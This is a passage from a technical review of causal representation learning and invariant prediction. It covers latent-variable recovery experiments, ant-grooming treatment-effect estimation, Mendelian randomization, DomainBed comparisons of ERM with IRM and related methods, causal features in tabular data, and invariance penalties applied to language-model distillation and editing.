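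**Several views of the same scene.** A method by Yao, Xu and colleagues learns the latents that two kinds of observation share. It recovered the three colours from the images paired with the readings of lamp current and light intensity, even though different lamp settings can produce similar readings, which violates one of the method's assumptions. It failed to recover either filter angle from the images paired with that filter's angle sensor, which should have been easier because the sensor's reading is almost exactly proportional to the angle. The image encoder did not learn the angle, although the sensor encoder did.

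Results on the simulated data were about as poor, so noise is not the main cause. The images also contained the necessary information, since a supervised network with the same architecture found it. One possible reason is that the overall dimming depends only on the difference between the angles. Angles of 10° and 40° dim the light as much as 50° and 80°, and only reflections at the edge of the image distinguish them. Gamella and colleagues guess at a similar explanation, but they cannot rule out that the training procedure, the architecture or the sample size was responsible.

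**Sequences with known interventions.** CITRIS, by Lippe and colleagues, learns from a time series labeled with which latent, if any, an intervention changed at each step. Even with 80,000 training observations, it failed on both real and simulated data. Gamella and colleagues left out a criterion from the original work for choosing among trained models because it requires the true latents. Intermediate scores gave no sign that this omission caused the failure. CITRIS has many interacting parts, and Gamella and colleagues could not determine which one failed.

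To rule out mistakes of their own, Gamella and colleagues ran preliminary tests in the original synthetic settings, searched widely over training settings and consulted the developers of the first two methods. They later corrected the paper after discussions with Francesco Locatello, a co-author of the multi-view method. The corrections clarify that different inputs do produce different images, and that R² need not be near zero for latents outside the shared block when the inputs are correlated. The corrected version still concludes that all three methods fail to recover the latents consistently. Theory is of limited help in explaining such failures. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), a review of the field, describes finite-sample accuracy and the effects of wrong assumptions as underexplored.

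More recent work has used the light tunnel for easier problems than recovering latents from images. Zhang and colleagues used it to look for the five direct causes of an infrared reading among 11 measured variables. *CIDER-FM* (2026) predicts how red light affects a sensor when the filter angles are hidden.

### Measuring a treatment effect from videos of ants

A scientist may need to recover only one latent variable to answer a particular causal question. Cadei, Lindorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Smoke and Mirrors in Causal Downstream Tasks*, built a benchmark for this case, ISTAnt. They applied one of two kinds of microparticle, chosen at random, to an ant and filmed how much two nestmates groomed it. Experts labelled the grooming in all 44 ten-minute videos. Because the treatment was random, its effect is the difference in average grooming between the two groups.

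The task is to estimate this effect using a model that is given labels for only some of the videos and predicts the rest. Suppose ants groom in 30% of frames under one treatment and 20% under the other, and a classifier gets 5% of frames wrong in each group. If every error in the first group is a missed grooming frame and every error in the second is a false detection, the predicted rate is 25% in both groups and the effect disappears. With the same accuracy, the estimate is exactly right if the errors cancel within each group.

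Cadei and colleagues trained 6,480 models on top of existing image encoders. Even among models with a balanced accuracy above 95%, the estimated effect was as much as 50% too high or too low. Choosing which videos to label by recording batch or camera position, instead of at random, generally increased the bias when labels were few. So did rounding each predicted probability to yes or no. When they chose the model with the smallest bias on a small validation set, they underestimated the effect by 11% in the most realistic setting, compared with 18% when they chose by accuracy.

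Methods for latent recovery were not tested because their assumptions do not fit the experiment. Methods based on interventions would need someone to intervene on the grooming, and anyone who could do that would already know when it occurred. Multi-view methods would need pairs of frames known to show the same behaviour, which requires labels. Most of the theory also assumes continuous latents, while grooming is either present or absent.

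Yao and colleagues, whose general argument about invariance is in the previous section, looked for an invariance that the experiment does offer. Grooming should look the same in every video, so they treated the videos as domains and used V-REx to penalize differences in risk between them. When the labelled videos came from only some of the batches, ERM's average bias was 100%, as large as the effect. V-REx with a penalty strength of 100 reduced the bias to 20%. Stronger penalties eventually worsened both accuracy and bias because the model began to lose information about grooming.

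This is evidence that a suitable invariance can improve a causal estimate, but not that the network recovered a latent variable without labels. Training was supervised and used the same penalty as ordinary invariant prediction.

T-MEX gives a more direct check on these models. For the ants, it tests whether a model's prediction still depends on the treatment once the true behaviour is known. Yao and colleagues computed it for 2,400 models. Among those with an accuracy above 80%, models that passed the test had a smaller average bias than those that failed (p = 0.005).

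*Prediction-Powered Causal Inferences* (Cadei et al., 2025) reports a valid effect estimate for an ant experiment with no human labels, using a model trained on a similar labelled experiment. The guarantee requires the predictions to be right on average for each treatment and experimental setting, a weaker condition than recovering every latent variable. The method also worked in cases where ERM failed even with standard invariance penalties.

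### Predicting the effects of gene perturbations

Experiments that silence or activate genes in individual cells supply many interventions with known targets, much like the data that latent causal models assume. But the true latent variables of a cell are unknown, so researchers score the models' predictions instead. A common task is to predict how activating two genes together changes the activity of all the others, given data from activating each gene alone.

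A simple baseline predicts the effect of combining two perturbations by adding their separate effects. If one perturbation raises the logarithm of a gene's activity by 1 and the other lowers it by 0.4, the baseline predicts a rise of 0.6. Another baseline predicts no change. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025), Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders compared five large pretrained models and two other neural networks with such baselines and found that none of the seven did better.

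These networks have no identifiability guarantees, so the comparison leaves open whether latent causal models can beat the baselines. But it does mean that outperforming another neural network is weak evidence of success. Prediction scores alone cannot show whether a failure comes from wrong assumptions, too few perturbations or poor training. A good score would not prove recovery either, because models with different latents can make the same predictions for new combinations, as the previous section explained.

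### Genetic variants as instruments

For some questions, recovering the latent variables up to an unknown transformation is enough. Mendelian randomization, a method in epidemiology, uses genetic variants as instruments, which are sources of variation in a possible cause that are unrelated to hidden influences on the outcome. For example, researchers can use variants that affect diabetes risk to estimate how diabetes affects heart disease. Ancestry can invalidate the method because it is related to both the variants people carry and the conditions they live in.

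*Addressing Instrument-Outcome Confounding in Mendelian Randomization through Representation Learning* (Huang, Robinson and Locatello, 2026) treats the observed variants as a mixture of two independent latent parts, W and V. W is a valid instrument and has the same distribution in every population, while V varies between populations and is related to the hidden influences. An autoencoder recovers W through features constrained to have the same distribution in every population.

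Let D be the possible cause and let the outcome be Y = θD + U, where U contains the hidden influences. Since W is independent of U,

cov(W, Y) = θ · cov(W, D)

and dividing one covariance by the other gives θ. Now suppose the autoencoder finds 5W + 3 instead of W. Both covariances become five times larger, and their ratio does not change. A nonlinear function of W is also independent of U, so it gives the same answer as long as its covariance with D is not zero.

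This works because W appears only as an instrument. If the outcome were latent and the learner recovered 5Y, the estimated effect would be five times too large. Yao and colleagues likewise say that an invertible transformation is harmless for an instrument, or for a confounder if the adjustment is flexible enough, but that estimating an average effect requires the treatment and outcome in their original units.

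Huang and colleagues tested the method with 652 real genetic variants from 8,000 people of East Asian ancestry and 8,000 of African ancestry. They separated the variants into ten components, used the one that differed most between the populations as V, and resampled the others so that they had the same distribution in both populations. They then simulated the possible causes and the outcome. The standard estimates had biases of up to 0.3, and adjusting for population reduced but did not eliminate this bias. The estimates based on the recovered W had a bias close to zero.

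The resampling made the invariance assumption true by construction, so the result shows that the method works on realistic genetic data when its assumptions hold, but not that real variants satisfy them. In separate simulations where W had two dimensions, estimating it with one dimension caused little bias, but estimating it with four increased both bias and variance, probably because the extra features picked up noise or parts of V. Using the recovered V as well made the estimates more precise, but it introduced substantial bias unless training forced the recovered W and V to be independent.

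## Invariant predictors against ordinary training

Most people who train a classifier on data from several hospitals want accurate predictions at the next hospital and don't need the latent variables. The simplest approach is ERM on the pooled data. Early comparisons between ERM and the invariance methods were hard to interpret because datasets, network sizes and tuning rules differed between papers.

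### The DomainBed comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common test called DomainBed. It has seven image datasets. Two consist of coloured and rotated digits, and the others are PACS, VLCS, the Terra Incognita camera-trap images, and two collections of objects in several styles, Office-Home and DomainNet. The nine training methods include ERM, IRM, GroupDRO and four that match feature distributions. Mixup, another of the nine, trains on blends of two examples. The protocol has four steps:

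1. Hide one domain and train on the others. Do this for every domain in turn.
2. For each method, train networks with 20 random choices of settings, such as the learning rate and the strength of the penalty.
3. Pick one of the 20 by a fixed rule, and measure its accuracy in the hidden domain.
4. Repeat the whole study three times with new random choices.

This required 45,900 networks. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over the seven datasets for three selection rules, which differ in the data used to compare the 20 networks.

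| Method | Held-out examples from the training domains | One training domain left out at a time | Held-out examples from the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| Domain-adversarial | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |

Under every rule, no method beat ERM's average by more than one point. ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison. On Office-Home, for example, it scored 67.5% against 65.5%. They attribute the improvement to a larger network, strong data augmentation, careful tuning and, for the rotated digits, more training images. The result suggests that some of the published gains over ERM came from weak baselines, but it doesn't refute the earlier work,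 because the other methods might also improve with the same changes.

### Choosing settings without test data

A penalty strength has to come from somewhere, and the usual source is accuracy on held-out data. In domain generalization, none of those data come from the domain that matters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included the third rule, which uses test-domain data, only as a reference, and they don't consider it a valid way to compare methods. On the coloured digits, the choice of rule mattered more than the choice between ERM and IRM:

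| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| One training domain left out at a time | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Held-out examples from the test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 |

The two-bit example accounts for the first row. Colour matches the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time in the three domains. When the 10% domain is held out, ERM predicts from colour and is right 10% of the time. When either of the others is held out, the training pool includes the 10% domain, so colour matches the label at most half the time across the pool. ERM then predicts from shape and is right 75% of the time. The average over the three cases is about 53%, close to the measured 52.0%. A predictor that always used shape would score 75%.

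When the 10% domain is hidden, the first rule can't find that predictor, because colour also does better than shape on the held-out training examples. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) describes the same problem in trained networks. Networks with high validation accuracy often did badly at test, and the paper attributes this to the spurious correlation in the validation set.

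Choosing settings by leaving out a whole domain can be worse. Suppose the 90% domain is hidden, so the training domains are the 80% and 10% ones. A network trained only on the first follows colour and is right 10% of the time on the second. A network trained only on the second learns the opposite of colour and is right 20% of the time on the first. A network that had learned nothing would score 50% on both, so this rule favours settings under which the network learns little, which may explain the low scores in the second row. It also disables IRM here, since IRM's penalty on differences between domains requires at least two domains and only one is left.

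When its settings are chosen using test-domain data, IRM comes within five points of the ideal 75. So some of its 20 settings work, but a user without that data couldn't tell which. IRM's advantage over ERM is also confined to this dataset. Averaged over the other six, IRM was 1.8 points behind ERM even when the settings for both were chosen using test-domain data.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. Any such rule must assume something about how the new domain relates to the old ones, and they believe such assumptions cannot be tested in advance.

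Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, propose judging features by their effect on predictions as well as by their stability. A feature can be stable but useless for prediction, for instance because it reflects a preprocessing artefact that all the domains share. They split the representation into segments and measure how often the classifier errs when one segment is kept and the rest come from other images, and how often it is still right when only that segment is replaced.

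This would filter out a useless feature such as X1·X2 in the two-bit example, but not X2. The scores depend on a classifier trained by ERM, which in that example follows X2. In the first training domain, the classifier's accuracy is 90% when X2 keeps its value and 50% when X2 is replaced at random. X2 therefore looks both sufficient and necessary, while X1 looks irrelevant.

### Scores in 2026

DomainBed is still in use, with newer methods and networks. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, report these accuracies, with settings chosen on held-out examples from the training domains:

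| Method | Network | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | ResNet-50 | 83.8 | 66.6 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 59.8 |
| CORAL | ResNet-50 | 83.5 | 66.0 | 43.8 | 39.2 | 58.1 |
| Fishr | ResNet-50 | 85.5 | 68.6 | 47.4 | 41.7 | 60.8 |
| SAGM | ResNet-50 | 86.4 | 69.4 | 48.8 | 43.2 | 61.9 |
| ERM | DeiT-S | 86.2 | 72.2 | 42.0 | 47.3 | 61.9 |
| GMoE | DeiT-S | 87.3 | 73.5 | 48.2 | 47.8 | 64.2 |
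| MESSI | DeiT-S | 90.9 | 76.1 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 66.2 |

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network and DeiT-S is a small transformer. SAGM looks for solutions where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. GMoE and the new method, MESSI, are mixtures of experts, in which a router sets how much each of several subnetworks contributes to the output for a given input.

Fishr, which penalizes differences in the spread of gradients, is one point ahead of ERM on the same network. Switching ERM from ResNet-50 to DeiT-S gains twice as much on average, though it loses five points on the camera-trap images. Implementation details can also produce a one-point difference. For example, on these four datasets, CORAL was 0.3 points ahead of ERM in the 2020 results but is 1.7 points behind in these results. The larger gains come from methods that also change the architecture or the optimizer, so they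 provide little evidence about invariance.

### Causal features in tables of personal data

Image benchmarks don't show whether the networks found the causal features. When the data is a table of named variables, a researcher can pick the causes by hand. Nastl and Hardt did this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) for 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

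They sorted the variables in each table by consulting published research, government sources and a medical practitioner. In the diabetes task, where the domains are racial groups, the sorting went as follows:

- Education, sex, marital status and past smoking are causal, because they almost certainly affect diabetes and the reverse is hard to argue.
- Obesity, diet and exercise are "arguably causal", because a diagnosis can also change them.
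- High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal, because diabetes raises the risk of both.

They then trained tree ensembles, neural networks and several invariance methods on each set of variables. They gave each method 50 tuning trials and kept the model that was most accurate in the training domains.

In all 16 tasks, models trained on all the variables had the highest accuracy in both the training domains and the new one, up to error bars. Accuracy fell at least as much in the new domain for models trained on only the causal variables, and in seven tasks it fell significantly less for models trained on all the variables. Adding anti-causal variables to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had any. In the eight tasks with enough domains to run IRM, V-REx and three related methods, none of these methods beat ordinary models trained on the arguably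 causal variables. Invariant causal prediction ran on six tasks and identified causes in only one.

The causal sets were often very small. The hospital mortality task has 7,491 variables, of which five counted as causal. In seven of the 16 tasks, models with only the causal variables did little more than predict the most common label. To guard against mistakes in how they classified variables, Nastl and Hardt removed each causal variable in turn, added single variables to the arguably causal sets, and tried 500 random subsets per task. The only exceptions came from a task about whether pupils answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill being tested improved accuracy in the new domain, although that skill is one of the clearest causes in the study.

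#### Mild shifts

The theory guarantees only that a predictor based on all the causes has the lowest worst-case error over interventions of any size on the other variables, which is less than this test required. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that a predictor with more variables can do much better when the interventions are mild, and in their simulations the causal variables did better only when the shift was strong.

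Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, make the same point with a simulation. In its simplest form, the target is

Y = X + sR + noise

where X, R and the noise are independent with variance 1, and X is the feature they call causal. Training takes place at s = 1. The predictor with both features is X + R, and its squared error in a new domain is 1 + (1 − s)². The predictor that uses X alone has an error of 1 + s².

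| s in the new domain | Both features | X alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

Dropping R helps only if its relation to Y loses more than half its strength. R is also a direct cause of Y in the equation as written, so changing s intervenes on the mechanism of Y. The example therefore illustrates the arithmetic of an unstable feature, whatever its causal role.

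#### Uncertain causes

Machlanski and colleagues also looked at how much each variable's relation to the target had changed between domains in the three tasks with the largest gaps. The relation had changed most for many of the variables labelled causal, including place of birth and race in the income prediction task, and had hardly changed for many of the others. Under modularity, the relation between a target and its full set of causes should stay the same, so either some labels are wrong or some causes are missing from the tables. They conclude that the study showed that the assumptions of the causal argument failed, but did not test the argument itself. Nastl and Hardt largely agree, saying that their findings leave the theory intact and show that its assumptions seldom hold in such data, so both readings lead to the same advice for someone choosing a method.

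Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen* (2026), blame a hidden common cause of the inputs and the target whose distribution changes between domains. Suppose Y = X + U + noise, where U is unmeasured and averages 0 in one region and 2 in another. A predictor fitted to X in the first region will be too low by about 2 in the second, even though X is a genuine cause. Adding a variable that records U, such as a postcode that reveals local pollution, makes the relation stable again, so dropping that variable does harm even though it causes nothing.

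Their experiments use the three nested sets of variables from the 2024 study and give these accuracies in new domains:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| GroupDRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

With all the variables, IRM is 12 points behind XGBoost in new domains, but it is also 14 points behind in the training domains. Its main problem here is probably a poor fit to the data rather than a failure to generalize.

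Nastl and Hardt offer a further explanation for the success of ordinary training. They argue that if every domain is a positive reweighting of every other, the best classifier in one is also the best in the rest. This is true when the weights depend only on the inputs, as when one hospital has more elderly patients, but it can fail when the weights also depend on the label. In the two-bit example, every combination of bits and label occurs in every domain, so the test domain is a positive reweighting of the training domains, yet the best classifier changes.

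### When a benchmark can reveal an advantage

If the spurious correlation still holds in the test domain, a method that discards it can only lose accuracy. In the two-bit example, a test domain where X2 agrees with Y 78% of the time would make ERM look robust, even though the correlation is weaker than in training.

Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, derive conditions of this kind. The spurious correlation must reverse in the test domain, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training domains are also more accurate in the test domain, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". On benchmarks that meet the conditions, the two accuracies are not strongly positively correlated, because relying more on the spurious feature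 raises accuracy in the training domains and lowers it in the test domain.

A strong correlation therefore suggests that a benchmark can't separate invariant predictors from ordinary ones, but it doesn't prove that the models are free of spurious features. If some models are better trained than others, both accuracies will rise together even when all the models rely on the background to the same extent.

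By this standard, most of DomainBed does not test IRM's main claim. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the domain changes the relation between image and label only in the coloured digits, while in the other datasets it changes how the images look. They also question whether anyone should expect a network trained on photographs to recognize cartoons, when collecting a few labelled cartoons would be easier.

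Even on the coloured digits, the results depend on which domains are available for training. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) adds a fourth domain to the usual three. When colour matched the label 70% of the time in the added domain, the baselines still failed in the domain where the correlation is reversed. When it matched 20% of the time, their worst accuracy came much closer to their median. This is consistent with the two-bit example. With training domains at 90%, 80% and 70%, colour matches the label 80% of the time in the pooled data and predicts it better than shape does. With 90%, 80% and 20%, colour matches only 63% of the time, so ERM follows shape without any penalty. An invariance method therefore has an advantage only when the correlation is strong in the pooled training data and breaks at test.

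Researchers can build such benchmarks, and Machlanski and colleagues agree that causal predictors show their benefit only when the shift is large enough. But a hospital can't learn how often correlations reverse in practice from a benchmark that was selected because its correlation reverses. The 16 tabular tasks are better evidence of that, and in those tasks the reversals were rare or mild enough for ordinary training to perform better.

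### Pretrained networks

Few people now train an image classifier from scratch. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that the standard definition of domain generalization omits pretrained weights, which can leak information about the test domain. A network pretrained on drawings has an advantage on the sketches in PACS, even if it is later trained only on photographs.

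The leak can be large when the data come from the web. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan and colleagues filtered a web-scale image collection by style, so that training on natural photographs excluded drawings and other renditions. They trained CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions, on the filtered data and found that similar images in the training set explained a significant part of its usual success on these styles. Broad pretraining is still practical because it makes many new domains familiar, but a high score after such training is weak evidence that the network would cope with a domain absent from the web.

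A network trained with ERM that relies on the background may still compute the animal's shape in its hidden layers but give it too little weight in the final layer. To test this, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, kept the features learned by ERM and retrained only the final layer on data without the spurious correlation. This matched or beat methods that need far more computation on standard tests. The gains from subspace recovery, which also replaces only the final classifier, also suggest that ERM can learn useful features but weight them badly.

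On such tasks, the feature map already contains the features an invariant predictor needs, and the remaining problem is to choose the last layer's weights. Choosing them requires some examples in which the correlation is broken, or domain labels that expose it. Retraining the last layer can't add a feature that the network never learned.

### Penalties in language models

Researchers have since tried invariance methods on language models, where the domain can be a subject area or a way of phrasing a question. In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) study distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's worked solutions. They had GPT-4.5 rewrite each reasoning problem in four versions with the same logical structure, set in mathematics, medicine, law and science. The small model was LLaMA-2-7B, released in 2023.

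For each parameter, the method computes the mean and variance V of the gradient across the four versions, then multiplies the mean by exp(−V/2). A parameter whose gradient is the same in all four versions gets its full update, while one with V = 2 gets 37% of it. The table gives accuracy in per cent on three of the four benchmarks. The ARB test includes subjects held out of training, the LogiQA 2.0 test uses different types of text from the training set, and the ReClor test is that benchmark's official set of harder questions.

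| Training | ARB | LogiQA 2.0 | ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.1 | 61.2 | 70.3 |
| IRM | 69.1 | 64.3 | 72.7 |
| V-REx | 69.8 | 64.9 | 73.1 |
| All four versions, plain average of the gradients | 75.1 | 70.4 | 78.4 |
| Gradient masking | 79.4 | 74.8 | 82.1 |

The first and fourth rows are hard to reconcile. The paper describes ordinary fine-tuning as using the full set of rewritten problems, and averaging the gradients without a mask is also ordinary training on those problems. Yet the two differ by eight to ten points, and the paper doesn't explain why. A version trained on a single subject scored 65.8% on ARB, close to the first row.

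The results depend on the baseline. Compared with the first row, IRM and V-REx gain two to five points and masking gains 12 to 14. Compared with the fourth row, masking gains about four points, and IRM and V-REx do worse than ordinary training. By the second comparison, most of the improvement would come from the rewritten problems. These resemble the known transformations discussed near the start, since each rewriting is meant to change the subject and preserve the logic.

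*Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies invariant learning to model editing, which changes one piece of a model's knowledge without fully retraining it. The edit should carry over to rephrased questions without changing unrelated answers. ODEdit, the paper's add-on for existing editors, combines a loss for the edited answer, a penalty for changing unrelated answers, an MMD penalty that aligns the features of original and rephrased prompts, and an IRM-style penalty on sensitivity to the prompt's context.

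Using ODEdit with the editor UniKE raised the accuracy of a model that answers questions about images from 94.3% to 96.6% on the edited questions, and from 87.2% to 89.3% on rephrased ones. After ten edits in a row, the gain on rephrased questions was larger, from 76.6% to 81.3%. Results with other editors were mixed. With MEND, for example, the share of unrelated image questions whose answers stayed the same fell from 94.2% to 91.8%.

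These gains come from the full method. Without the MMD penalty, accuracy on rephrased questions was 86.6%, slightly below UniKE alone, so that penalty seems necessary for the improvement. The main tables include no version that removes only the IRM-style penalty. In a plot of different strengths for this penalty, fixed values that were too low or too high did worse than one adjusted during training, but that comparison doesn't show how much the penalty adds to the other three terms.

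### Features shared by only some domains

All these methods require a relation that holds in every training domain. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this requirement becomes more restrictive as domains are added. They score a feature map by the information it carries about the label, minus a penalty for each pair of domains whose feature distributions differ given the label. Each new domain adds pairs whose penalties are zero or positive, so the best achievable score can't rise. If the best maps satisfy every constraint exactly, the information they carry about the label can't rise either. The argument concerns P(Φ(X) | Y), but adding domains also tightens the other two invariance conditions.

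Suppose there are four domains and three binary features. X1 agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain. X2 agrees 90% of the time in the first two domains and 60% in the others, and X3 does the reverse. Only X1 is invariant across all four, so a globally invariant predictor is right 75% of the time. A predictor that used X2 in the first two domains and X3 in the others would be right 90% of the time.

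The theorem alone doesn't show that global invariance is a mistake, because a method also loses information about the label when it correctly drops a spurious feature, as with X2 in the original example. Whether the loss matters depends on the new domain. If the new domain resembles one of the two groups, and the input reveals which, using that group's own feature is better. If X2's correlation with the label reverses in the new domain, the predictor that switches between features can fail badly, while the one based on X1 is still right 75% of the time.

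MESSI puts the idea into practice with six experts. For each expert and class, it measures how much the router relies on that expert in each domain, and it aligns features mainly between domains where that reliance is high. Two further terms encourage the router to commit to few experts for each input and to use all of them over the whole dataset. On PACS, Nguyen and colleagues compared several versions of the same architecture:

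| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No alignment | 89.1 |
| Alignment across all domains | 87.1 |
| Alignment across random pairs of domains | 87.0 |
| Selective alignment, without the two routing terms | 89.0 |
| Full method | 90.9 |

Aligning all the domains lowered the score by two points, which supports the argument. Selective alignment avoided that loss but gave no gain without the routing terms. The architecture also accounts for much of the lead over ERM, since the version without alignment is already 2.9 points above ERM on the same transformer.

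A second experiment used rotated and coloured digits and divided a fixed number of training images among more and more domains. With a weak CORAL penalty, accuracy peaked at 72.0% and fell to 69.4% with the most domains. With a penalty 500 times stronger, accuracy fell from 67.7% to 59.8%. MESSI's accuracy fell from 75.3% to 73.5%. The theory predicts the larger drop under the stronger penalty. However, each domain also had fewer images as the number of domains grew, and the summary of results has no row for ERM, so we can't tell from it how much accuracy would have fallen without any penalty.
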